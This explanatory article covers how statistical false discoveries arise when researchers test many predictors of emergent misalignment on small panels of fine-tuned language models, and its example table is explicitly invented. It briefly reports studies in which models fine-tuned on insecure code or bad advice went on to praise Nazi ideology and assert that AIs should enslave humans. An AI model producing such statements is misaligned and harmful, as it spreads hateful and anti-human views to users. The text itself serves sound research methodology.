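# False discoveries from searching for predictors on small panels of AI models, and how to guard against them

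## What a small-panel experiment is

A small-panel experiment measures one behaviour in each of a few AI models, often a dozen or fewer, and looks for a property that explains why some models show more of the behaviour than others. The design is common in alignment research, which studies whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, because many people in the field can afford to train only a handful of models. If the first property doesn't fit the measurements, the researcher can keep trying others on the same models. With so few models, one of those properties will eventually fit by chance. The result is a false discovery, a pattern that disappears when somebody trains new models and looks again.

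### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.

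A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In fine-tuning, it determines things like the order of the training examples, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models. For example, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Three of the models became significantly more misaligned with one seed but not with the other.

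An activation is a number that a model computes internally while it processes text. A circuit is a small group of internal components, and the connections between them, that together produce one identifiable behaviour.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed dataset. In the best-known case, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also produced text praising Nazi ideology and asserting that AIs should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o, though critics have disputed the choice of questions.

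The size of the effect varies widely. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a reported misalignment rate depends on the fine-tuning dataset, the model and the training setup. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. The practical reason to search for predictors is to learn, before fine-tuning a model, how badly a given dataset will affect it.

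### Twelve models and one predictor

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes twelve copies of one open model, each on a different dataset of flawed advice, then puts the same questions to every copy and counts the misaligned answers. A second language model usually judges the answers. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), the judge model scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish out of the count.

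The researcher also has an idea about why the copies differ. Turner and colleagues made a second version of their medical dataset with notably worse advice (for example, eating a rusty nail, where the first version wrongly recommended iron supplements) and got a much higher misalignment rate. They guessed that the difference could be measured by comparing the probabilities the original model assigns to the good and bad answers. We call this gap the surprise score. The researcher can compute it for every dataset before any training. The figures below are invented.

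| Model | Surprise score before training | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 12% |
| B | 0.6 | 19% |
| C | 0.7 | 9% |
| D | 0.8 | 18% |
| E | 1.0 | 8% |
| F | 1.1 | 27% |
| G | 1.2 | 21% |
| H | 1.4 | 31% |
| I | 1.5 | 14% |
| J | 1.7 | 24% |
| K | 1.8 | 33% |
| L | 2.2 | 24% |

The twelve models are the *panel*, the fixed set on which the study measures its outcome. Each model is a *unit*, one independent member of the panel (though copies of a single base model are not fully independent). The *outcome* is the behaviour to be explained, here the misalignment rate. The *predictor* is the measured property that supposedly forecasts the outcome, here the surprise score.

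The unit is the model, not the individual answer. With 1,000 answers from model F, chance variation in its rate of 27% is about 1.4 percentage points, and with 10,000 it would be less than half a point. But the researcher wants to know whether surprising datasets produce more misaligned models, and for that purpose model F supplies one row of the table however many answers it gives.

Sampling more answers from a model takes little compute, but every new row takes another training run. Published studies therefore tend to have many answers and few models. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than a million responses, but their correlation between model size and misalignment rests on 13 models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, wrote 1,414 test questions and sampled 50 or 100 answers to each, or at least 70,000 answers per model, but their table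 for these questions covers five fine-tuned models. Some panels are larger, such as the eight models and thirteen datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, but a researcher with one rented graphics card will struggle to match that scale.

The right unit depends on the claim. Zhang and colleagues also used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers, and their predictions accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. The questions are the right units for a claim about questions put to one particular model, and there are plenty of them. But a claim about fine-tuned models in general still rests on only a few models.

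### Correlation, p-values and power

The usual summary of such a table is the correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. Writing x for the surprise score, y for the misalignment rate, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

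In the example, the averages are 1.2 and 20, the numerator is 29.2, and the two sums under the square root are 3.2 and 742. This gives r = 0.60, which looks like a fairly convincing upward trend on a graph.

Chance alone could produce such a correlation. The *null hypothesis* is that the surprise score has no relation to the misalignment rate. If so, any of the twelve rates could equally well have been paired with any of the twelve scores. In a *permutation test*, the researcher therefore keeps the scores in place, shuffles the rates among the models, recomputes r, and repeats this many times. Twelve rates have 479,001,600 possible orderings, so in practice a program draws several thousand at random. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as far from zero as the real one.

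For r = 0.60 and twelve units, a standard formula gives a p-value of about 0.04, and shuffling gives a similar figure. This means that if the surprise score were irrelevant, about one panel in twenty-five would still show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative.

The p-value is calculated by assuming the surprise score is irrelevant, so it cannot measure how probable that assumption is. A p-value of 0.04 therefore doesn't mean the score has a 4% chance of being irrelevant. Even people who know statistics well make this mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret such results and found misunderstandings in every group. In one of the studies, 80% of the methodology instructors got at least one of six true-or-false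 questions wrong.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that a p-value depends on every assumption behind its calculation, including the assumption that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. This condition is less familiar but matters more for small panels. A researcher who tried six other predictors first and reports only the surprise score has broken it, so the p-value of 0.04 can no longer be interpreted in the usual way.

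Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is at or below a *significance threshold*, usually 0.05, which they should fix before they see the data. With twelve units, the standard formula gives a p-value of 0.05 at a correlation of about 0.58 in either direction, so the example just passes. A *false positive* is a result that passes although the null hypothesis is true. In a single planned test at the 0.05 threshold, a worthless predictor has a 5% chance of producing a false positive.

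*Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect a relation that exists. It depends on the strength of the relation and the number of units. If the true correlation between surprise and misalignment were 0.5, a test on a twelve-model panel would reach significance only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the test would fail and the researcher might drop a good idea. Because a failed test on such a small panel is only weak evidence against a predictor, it is also easy to justify moving on to the next one.

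### Exploratory and confirmatory work

The same correlation can come from exploratory or confirmatory research. Exploratory research looks through data for patterns and produces hypotheses. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis that the researchers stated beforehand. In *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) add that the test should at least use different data from the data that suggested the hypothesis. They treat the two kinds of research as ends of a continuum, and a single study can contain both. Exploration should be sensitive enough to miss few promising ideas, while confirmation should weed out the false positives that a sensitive search lets through.

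In the running example, the order of events determines whether the result is confirmatory or exploratory. It is confirmatory if the researcher wrote down "a higher surprise score will go with a higher misalignment rate" and fixed the test before training the twelve models. It is exploratory if the researcher trained the models first, noticed from the rates that the worst datasets contained rather odd advice, and then invented the surprise score to capture the oddness. The table, the correlation and the p-value would be identical in both cases, but in the second the researcher needs new models to test the idea.

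Exploratory research is not inferior to confirmatory research, or the reverse, but presenting one as the other causes problems. In *Position*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers present most empirical machine-learning work as confirmatory when readers should treat it as exploratory. They attribute this more to a general lack of awareness and pressure to publish positive results than to deliberate deception. Alignment researchers know a version of this distinction. In *How I think about my research process*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda separates an exploration stage, for gaining information, from a later stage for testing hypotheses. These stages are harder to keep separate when researchers have to use the same dozen models for both.

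### A circuit study with three models

A very small panel can yield many measurements. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model: one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless recommendations for extreme sports. They gave each copy 168 prompts and sampled eight answers per prompt, for 1,344 answers per model and 4,032 in all. The misalignment rates were 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model.

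For a claim about fine-tuned models, this is a panel of three units. If someone tries to explain why the financial model came out worst, a property unrelated to misalignment, such as the average length of the training examples, still has a one in three chance of ranking the financial dataset first. Three rates have only six orderings, so no permutation test across these models could give a p-value below one in six, however many prompts were used.

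Haseeb and Tahir asked instead whether the three models rely on the same attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in a text to another. They used activation patching, copying the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original model and measuring how far this moved the original model's activations towards a pattern typical of misaligned answers. They ranked 368 heads this way, and three heads were in the top five for all three models.

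Three lists drawn at random from 368 heads would almost never overlap this much, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The heads also affect behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model, then sampled 16 answers to each of nine prompts. The financial model's misalignment rate fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random heads from the same layers left it at 55.3% on average. The effect was weaker in the medical model, where the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with 33.5% for random heads.

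All three models descend from one original model, and all three training runs used seed 0, so the shared heads could be specific to this model and training recipe. Haseeb and Tahir computed the confidence intervals by resampling prompts, so the intervals show how the result might change with other prompts but not with another training run.

The study used 50 prompts to find the heads, ten more for intermediate checks and a separate nine for the final test, so the final test is close to confirmatory with respect to prompts. But the study set aside no models for that test, and used the same three to identify the shared heads and to test them. Haseeb and Tahir state that their results do not establish that the same heads recur across architectures or training seeds, and they propose testing this with independent training runs and new prompts.

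## Testing one predictor after another on the same panel

Serial predictor hunting means testing one predictor after another against the same measured rates on the same panel of models until one fits. In the running example, the researcher might have started with the average length of the training answers, then tried predictors such as the final training loss and the share of medical terms, and found on the seventh attempt that the surprise score fit. Each predictor may be sensible, and the researcher may calculate every p-value correctly.

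Trying several predictors becomes misleading when a paper reports only the best one, with a p-value calculated as if it had been the only candidate. Zhang and colleagues instead reported on all three that they examined, which were training loss, activations from before fine-tuning, and the changes in activations that fine-tuning caused. They also reported that changing the learning schedule failed to give them strong runs with better alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

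### Related practices

Researchers often call anything of this kind *p-hacking*. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) gives the usual definition, a collection of strategies aimed at turning non-significant results into significant ones, and lists twelve of them. That definition depends on the researcher's aim, but someone searching for predictors may simply have had a new idea after the old one failed. The probabilities below are the same in both cases.

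*Hypothesising after the results are known* means presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as if it had been made before seeing them. A researcher who writes down each hypothesis before testing it avoids this, but can still find a false positive on the tenth attempt.

*Adding data until a result appears* means enlarging the panel instead of changing the predictor. The researcher keeps the surprise score, trains two more models whenever the result is not significant, and stops when the p-value drops below 0.05.

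A researcher can also repeat the whole experiment. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* models someone who runs slight variations of one experiment and stops at the first significant result or gives up after k failures. Each of these attempts produces new data, whereas on a reused panel a single odd model (say, one with an unlucky seed) influences every test in the series.

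### The chance of at least one false positive

A useless predictor passes a test at significance threshold a with probability a, so it fails with probability 1 − a. If k useless predictors are independent of one another, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − a)^k. The probability that at least one passes is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^k.

At the usual threshold of 0.05, this probability is 23% for five predictors, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty, and it first exceeds 50% at fourteen. Statisticians call the probability of at least one false positive among a defined set of tests the *family-wise error rate*.

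Tests of unrelated predictors can be independent even when they use the same twelve models. A permutation test compares how well a predictor matches the actual rates with how well it matches shuffled ones, and a second, unrelated predictor has its own chance of matching the actual rates by luck. The formula requires unrelated predictors, but it doesn't require new outcomes for each test.

Real candidates are often related. For instance, the surprise score probably rises and falls with the training loss at the first step. If two predictors are identical, testing the second adds no risk. If two useless predictors correlate at 0.9, the chance of at least one false positive is about 7%, compared with just under 10% if they are independent. The formula therefore usually overestimates the risk for related predictors. However the predictors are related, the true risk can't exceed k × a. The Bonferroni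 correction uses this limit to set a stricter threshold for each test.

Related predictors create a different problem, because their false positives tend to occur together. If one of the two predictors above passes by luck, the other will also pass more than half the time. A researcher who then reports that "two separate measures" agree is counting the same chance result twice.

### The best of twenty useless predictors

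The same reasoning shows how strong the winning correlation will look. For twelve models and roughly bell-shaped measurements, the probability that a useless predictor's correlation lies between −x and +x is

F(x) = (315/128) × (x − 4x³/3 + 6x⁵/5 − 4x⁷/7 + x⁹/9).

F(0.576) is 0.95, which matches the significance cut-off of about 0.58 in the last section. The probability that the correlations of k independent useless predictors all fall within ±x is F(x)^k. Solving F(x)^k = 1/2 for x gives the median size of the strongest correlation among them.

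| Useless predictors tried | Chance of at least one significant result | Median strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.61 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.69 |

The surprise score's correlation of 0.60 is mildly surprising if the researcher tested nothing else. It would be unremarkable as the best of seven, since seven useless predictors produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in four. With twenty useless predictors, the median best correlation is slightly stronger than 0.60.

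### Why the winning correlation is too large

A search also exaggerates the strength of predictors that really work. Suppose the true correlation between a predictor and misalignment is 0.3. On a panel of twelve, the measured correlation could easily be 0.1 or 0.5, and neither would be significant. Only a correlation above about 0.58 is significant, so any positive result the researcher reports will be at least 1.9 times the true value. The predictor reaches significance about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured correlation averages about 0.67.

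Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010) demonstrated the effect by simulation in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with 40 observations and eight candidate predictors. One predictor had a real but weak effect of 0.05 and the other seven had none. A standard automatic procedure then chose which predictors to keep. When it kept the weak one, the estimated effect averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. The procedure kept this predictor mainly in datasets where chance had exaggerated its effect, though it did not keep it too often overall. Averaging the estimates over all possible combinations of predictors, instead of choosing one combination, gave 0.031, which is too low but much closer to the true value.

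The exaggerated correlation can also make the next experiment too small. A researcher who believes the correlation is 0.67 will calculate that 15 new models are enough for an 80% chance of confirming it. If the true correlation is 0.3, that chance requires about 85 models, and a test on 15 will fail to detect the correlation about four times in five. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the predictor was worthless.

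### Freedman's paradox

When no single predictor fits well, a researcher may combine several, but the combination can appear to fit even if none of them is related to the outcome. In 1983, the statistician David Freedman generated random numbers for 100 observations of an outcome and 50 unrelated predictors. He kept the predictors that looked promising and fitted a new regression, a formula that estimates the outcome from a weighted sum of predictors, using only those. The new regression appeared to have considerable explanatory power, and some of its predictors were highly significant. This result is known as Freedman's paradox.

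A regression with enough predictors can fit any outcome. With k useless predictors and n observations, it accounts on average for k/(n − 1) of the variation. On a panel of twelve models, six useless predictors therefore account on average for 6/11, or 55%, of the variation in misalignment, and eleven account for all of it.

The usual measures of uncertainty fail for predictors selected by a search. Lukacs and colleagues repeated the exercise with 40 observations and 20 useless predictors. The 95% confidence intervals for the predictors that the automatic procedure kept should have contained the true value, zero, 95% of the time, but they did so only 42% of the time. The procedure added a predictor if its p-value was 0.15 or less. With a limit of 0.05, the figure would have been 0%, because the procedure would have added only predictors whose intervals excluded zero.

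### Predictors designed around earlier misses

The candidates so far could all have been listed in advance. In practice, a researcher looks at the graph, sees which models the last predictor got wrong, and designs the next one to get them right.

In the running example, models C, E and I fall furthest below the trend line, with misalignment rates 6 to 10 percentage points lower than their surprise scores predict. Suppose the researcher reads these three models' datasets and notices that they are the only ones whose answers end by recommending a professional. This could plausibly soften the bad advice, so the researcher halves their surprise scores. The correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and the p-value falls from 0.04 to 0.002.

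Although the researcher computed only two predictors, correcting for two tests is not enough, because the outcomes guided the choice of the second. That correction would set a threshold of 0.025 for each test, and the p-value of 0.002 is well below it. But if models B, G and K had been the ones out of line, the researcher would have read their datasets instead and looked for something they shared. Datasets of several thousand texts differ in tone, length, vocabulary, layout and many other ways, so that search would also have had a good chance of success. There are 220 ways to choose three models out of twelve, and each could have led to a different second predictor.

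Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a general rule for such cases. If the earlier results could have taken N different forms, and each would have led to a test with error probability a, the overall error probability is at most N × a. For N = 220 and a = 0.05, this limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee an error rate of 5%, the second predictor would need a p-value below 0.00023, and its actual p-value is about eight times that. The rule describes the worst case, so the true error rate may be much lower. But a graph shows more than which three models missed, so N may be larger than 220.

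By the same rule, counting the tests is enough if the researcher learns only that a predictor failed, without seeing the results for individual models. Failure is then the only result the researcher can react to, so the next predictor can't be tailored to particular misses.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an even simpler example. An analyst has many attributes that are pure noise, checks whether each is positively or negatively related to the target, flips the sign of the negative ones, and averages them all into a single score. With d attributes and n observations, the score's apparent strength averages √(2d/(πn)), although its true strength is zero.

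The same trick works on a panel of twelve models. Suppose a researcher measures ten properties unrelated to misalignment, flips the sign of any that correlate negatively with it, and adds them all up into a "risk index". The index will typically have a correlation slightly above 0.6 with misalignment, and it will pass a test at the 0.05 threshold roughly 70% of the time. Someone who counted the ten properties and the index as eleven independent tests would expect at least one false positive only 43% of the time. That count is too low because the ten choices of sign allow 1,024 different indices, and the researcher used the outcomes to pick one with a high correlation.

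More data does not necessarily solve the problem. In a simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 random attributes and assigned each data point one of two labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They put 10,000 data points in a training set and 10,000 in a holdout set, kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both, and built a classifier from 500 of them. Its measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets. The holdout estimate was too high because the holdout set had also been used to choose the attributes.

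*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of error that can all occur in one search: picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and adapting new candidates to earlier results on the same data. All three are more likely when the panel is a dozen expensive models. Picking the best candidate and testing repeatedly would cause false positives even with new data for every round, but standard corrections can account for both by counting tests. Adaptation arises only when data are reused, and it violates those corrections' assumption that nobody chose the candidates by looking at the data.

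### How many positive findings are true

A researcher with a significant result wants to know how likely it is to be real. This depends on how many of the predictors people test are any good. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, writes R for the ratio of real to useless relationships among those tested. The share of significant findings that are true is then

(power × R) / (power × R + a).

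In the last section, a predictor with a true correlation of 0.5 had about 40% power on a panel of twelve models. Suppose, optimistically, that half of all candidate predictors are real, so R is 1. Out of 200 candidates, 100 are real and 40 of them pass, along with 5 of the 100 useless ones, so 40 of the 45 significant findings (89%) are true. Now suppose, pessimistically, that there is one real predictor for every twenty useless ones. Out of 210 candidates, 10 are real and 4 of them pass, along with 10 of the 200 useless ones, so only 4 of the 14 significant findings (29%) are true.

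Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, points out that the formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds after the study are R multiplied by power/a. Here power/a is 0.40/0.05, or 8. One significant result on a twelve-model panel therefore raises the odds from 1:1 to 8:1 for the optimist and from 1:20 to 8:20 for the pessimist.

Ioannidis also includes a bias term, u, the share of analyses that researchers report as findings when they should have come out negative. Researchers can introduce this bias by adjusting a failed predictor until it fits the models it missed. If they turn one failure in five into a reported finding this way, the share of findings that are true falls to 68% for the optimist and 10% for the pessimist.

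The formula doesn't include the number of earlier failures. If all the candidates are equally promising and the tests are independent, a predictor that passes on the twentieth attempt is as likely to be real as one that passes on the first. A longer search mainly raises the chance of having something to report. But candidates are rarely equally promising. Most people try their best ideas first, so R falls as the search goes on, and a long run of failures suggests that R was low from the start. A reader who sees only the predictor that passed will probably judge it as if it had been the researcher's best idea.

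R can be very low in genetics. Ioannidis imagines a study of 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that only just reaches significance is twelve times as likely to be real as it was before the study, but the probability is still only about 0.1%. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six held up consistently. Chance findings were one of several causes of this inconsistency, along with low power and selective publication.

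Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a reply to Ioannidis, agree that false claims are more common than many people think but find his proof partly circular. They argue that his model discounts evidence so heavily that no study could provide more than modest evidence against the null hypothesis. The formula above also gives the same result for a p-value of 0.049 as for one of 0.0001. It is therefore best used to see how much a conclusion depends on R, which nobody has measured for predictors of misalignment.

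### Predictors with a theoretical rationale

There is a reason to expect the surprise score to work, so a researcher might argue that the six unrelated failures before it shouldn't count against it. The formula supports this argument only if predictors with a convincing rationale are more likely to be real. For example, if they are real half the time and other predictors only one time in twenty-one, a predictor with a significant result is 89% likely to be real if it has a good rationale and 29% likely if it doesn't.

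Economists have published many predictors of stock returns, which can be tested on data from later years. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) compares published predictors with ones found by brute force. The brute-force search built 29,000 trading strategies from 240 accounting variables and kept those that passed a conventional significance threshold over the same periods as the published ones. After those periods ended, the two groups earned similar returns, regardless of the type of theory behind the published predictors. Returns declined somewhat more for predictors that economists had explained as a reward for taking risk than for the rest, though the difference was only marginally significant.

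The comparison is imperfect because investors may have traded on the published patterns and so weakened them. Alignment also differs in that researchers can intervene on a model directly to test an explanation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a plausible explanation as a substitute for new data.

It also matters when the researcher comes up with the rationale. After seeing that three datasets with disclaimers produced well-behaved models, a researcher can easily explain why a disclaimer should soften bad advice. If the models had behaved badly, the researcher could just as easily have argued that disclaimers make bad advice more credible. A rationale that fits either result doesn't raise R, but one written down before measuring the outcomes, with a predicted direction, might.

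In alignment research, some previously proposed predictors have held up better than others. Earlier work had proposed that abrupt changes in the weights that LoRA trains are a signature of emergent misalignment. The proposed mechanism was reasonable, but Rao and colleagues found that these changes did not consistently accompany misaligned behaviour during training. Model size has more support as a predictor. Several groups had already suggested a link before Schreiber and Goldstein reported a correlation of 0.67 with a p-value of 0.012. Testing about 57 independent useless predictors would give an even chance of at least one p-value that low.

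### Measured false-discovery rates

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the results that researchers declare positive. Nobody appears to have measured it for predictors found on panels of AI models. To do so, researchers would need to collect many published predictors and test each on newly trained models.

The closest measurement of false discoveries comes from searches for behaviour patterns in a single model. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models search other models for patterns, such as dishes for which the target writes longer recipes in French than in English, or situations in which it draws cats of a particular colour too often. They tried five search methods from earlier work, some of which adapted their questions to previous answers. The searching model decided what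 counted as a discovery without a statistical test. They then checked each discovery with 100 new queries and estimated false discovery rates between 40% and 95%.

These figures show that a capable searcher can be wrong most of the time, even with a plausible explanation for every pattern. They do not apply directly to panels, because the searches had no significance threshold and their claims concerned one model's answers, which are easy to sample again. Such errors matter more as researchers delegate the search to AI agents, which can propose and test hundreds of predictors in an afternoon.

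Sun and colleagues studied a search that did compare every candidate on data. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies types of forest, and the search used an evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples to decide which changes to keep. They checked the accepted changes on a separate set of 50,000 examples. Up to 20.7% of those changes were not real improvements, depending on the rule for accepting them. The evaluation sets were more than a hundred times larger than a panel of twelve models.

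## Forking paths inside a single test

A researcher who tries only one predictor and calculates only one p-value can still have more than the nominal 5% risk of a false positive if they choose the details of the test after looking at the data. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) named this problem. *Forking paths* are choices of data, measure or analysis that would have been different if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken wrote for honest researchers, who know they ran a single analysis and so assume that warnings about p-hacking don't apply to them.

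### Gelman and Loken's argument

A p-value compares the actual result with results from imaginary datasets that have no real effect, such as the shuffled panels of a permutation test. This comparison depends on which test the researcher would have run on each imaginary dataset, and the standard calculation assumes it would always have been the same one.

A scientific hypothesis, however, usually fits many statistical results. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether setting maths questions in the context of health care or the military affects Democrats' and Republicans' scores differently. An effect only among men would fit the hypothesis, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher could also divide a seven-point scale of party loyalty into Democrats and Republicans in several ways.

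The researcher looks at the data, chooses the version of the test that makes most sense, and runs it once. With different data, the same researcher might have chosen a different version. Even with no real effect, far more than 5% of possible datasets can therefore give a significant result, because the choice of test depends on the data.

Gelman and Loken write y for the data and φ for the analytic choices. A test fixed in advance is T(y; φ). A test with forking paths is T(y; φ(y)), because the choices depend on the data. "Fishing" means running many tests and reporting the best one. Researchers who are told that their test has forking paths often reply that they did not fish. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they fixed the test in advance.

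In the running example, suppose the surprise score is useless and the researcher has no firm view about its direction. The researcher plots the twelve models, sees that misalignment rates rise with the score, and runs a one-sided test for a positive correlation. This lowers the correlation needed for significance to about 0.50, from 0.58 for a two-sided test. If the rates had fallen, the researcher would have tested for a negative correlation. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and they can't both be significant, so the true risk is 10%, even though the researcher ran only one test.

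Excluding data is another common fork. Model I has a much lower misalignment rate than its surprise score predicts. If the researcher notices this, finds that many of the model's answers are incoherent, and drops it, the correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.67 and the p-value falls from 0.04 to about 0.025. Dropping model K instead would reduce the correlation to 0.52, with a p-value of 0.10. A rule about incoherent answers may be reasonable, but the researcher would probably not have looked for one if model I had been on the trend line.

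Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn had earlier called this flexibility *researcher degrees of freedom*. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), they simulated a researcher who could choose between two outcome measures, add participants, adjust for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four options available, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 61%. That figure assumes the researcher tries the combinations and reports any significant result without disclosing the search. The risk is smaller for someone who makes one choice after a glance at the data.

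### Objections to the argument

Anyone who uses a p-value has already agreed to reason about data that never occurred. Gelman and Loken use this point to defend criticising researchers for analyses they never ran, though they accept that such criticism is odd.

Stating a hypothesis beforehand removes forking paths only if the hypothesis specifies the test. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could guess the future position of erotic pictures, though not of other pictures, more often than chance. When critics complained about the number of possible comparisons, Bem and two colleagues answered that the hypothesis had always concerned erotic pictures. Gelman and Loken don't dispute this, but they reply that worse-than-chance guessing would also have fitted the theory, since arousal might interfere with precognition, and so would a difference between men and women.

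The argument shows that a p-value can't be taken at face value, but not that the finding is false. It also doesn't give the true error rate, because nobody observes what the researcher would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken add that forking paths would matter little with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. A panel of twelve models has none of these unless the effect is very large.

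### Forking paths combined with serial hunting

In serial predictor hunting, the researcher actually runs each test, so a careful one can count them, and may analyse every predictor in the same way. Forking paths can occur even when the researcher runs only one test on one predictor, so there may be no series of tests to count.

A project can test many predictors and also have forking paths within each test. If forking paths raise the false-positive risk of each test to b, the family-wise error rate for k independent useless predictors becomes 1 − (1 − b)^k. For example, choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the graph raises the risk per test from 5% to 10%. The chance of at least one false positive then rises from 30% to 52% for seven predictors, and from 64% to 88% for twenty.

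With k predictors and m possible analyses of each, the risk can reach k × m × a. It is usually lower because analyses of the same predictor overlap heavily. But a correction that counts only the predictors doesn't account for the multiple analyses of each one.

### Forks in fine-tuning studies

The misalignment rate itself depends on many choices. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, scored the same answers under different rules. Judge models often give an alignment score of exactly 30, the usual cut-off for a misaligned answer. For a model fine-tuned on a legal dataset, the misalignment rate was 26.87% if a score of 30 did not count as misaligned and 42.00% if it did. When Gupta and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, the rate was 32.71% under either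 rule.

The choice of judge also affects the measured rate. For a model fine-tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences, replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-5 mini as the judge raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02% on the same answers and with the same threshold.

Such changes can affect a search for predictors because they raise some models' rates more than others. Counting scores of exactly 30 added 15 points for the legal dataset, 6 for the aesthetic preferences and 4 for a dataset of harmless answers about excrement. The correlation would stay the same if every model's rate rose by the same number of points or in the same proportion. Because the increases are uneven, a researcher who changes the rule after seeing the scatter plot may also change which predictor fits.

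The choice of evaluation questions is another fork. Zhang and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as broad yet uneven across questions, so different questions can favour different models. The wording of the training data also matters. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice. The model appeared to recover within 40 examples and to stay aligned even after further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again.

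Researchers also choose training settings, which differ widely between studies. Gupta and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.0001 and went through the data three times. The 2026 benchmark study *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used one-tenth of that rate and went through the data once. Researchers must also pick a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training. The last checkpoint, the most misaligned one and the last fully coherent one are all defensible choices.

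Two sets of questions, two judges, two rules for a score of 30, two ways to calculate the score and two checkpoints combine to give 32 possible misalignment rates for each model, before the researcher makes any choices about the predictor.

### Forks in interpretability studies

Interpretability researchers have even more options because they study a model's internal activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces activations for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The researcher must choose a layer, a token position and a distance measure for comparing activations. With 48 layers, two plausible token positions and three distance measures, the researcher can test 288 versions of one predictor.

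In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fine-tuned model gives worse answers to questions that resemble its training data. They measured resemblance by comparing activations in the original model. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73.

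This figure depends on several choices. Li and colleagues reported the layer with the strongest correlation and used the last token of each question. They kept 822 of 2,000 candidate questions, dropping those that seemed unlikely to draw a harmful answer. They also sorted the questions by distance into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the noise in individual answers and so tends to strengthen the correlation.

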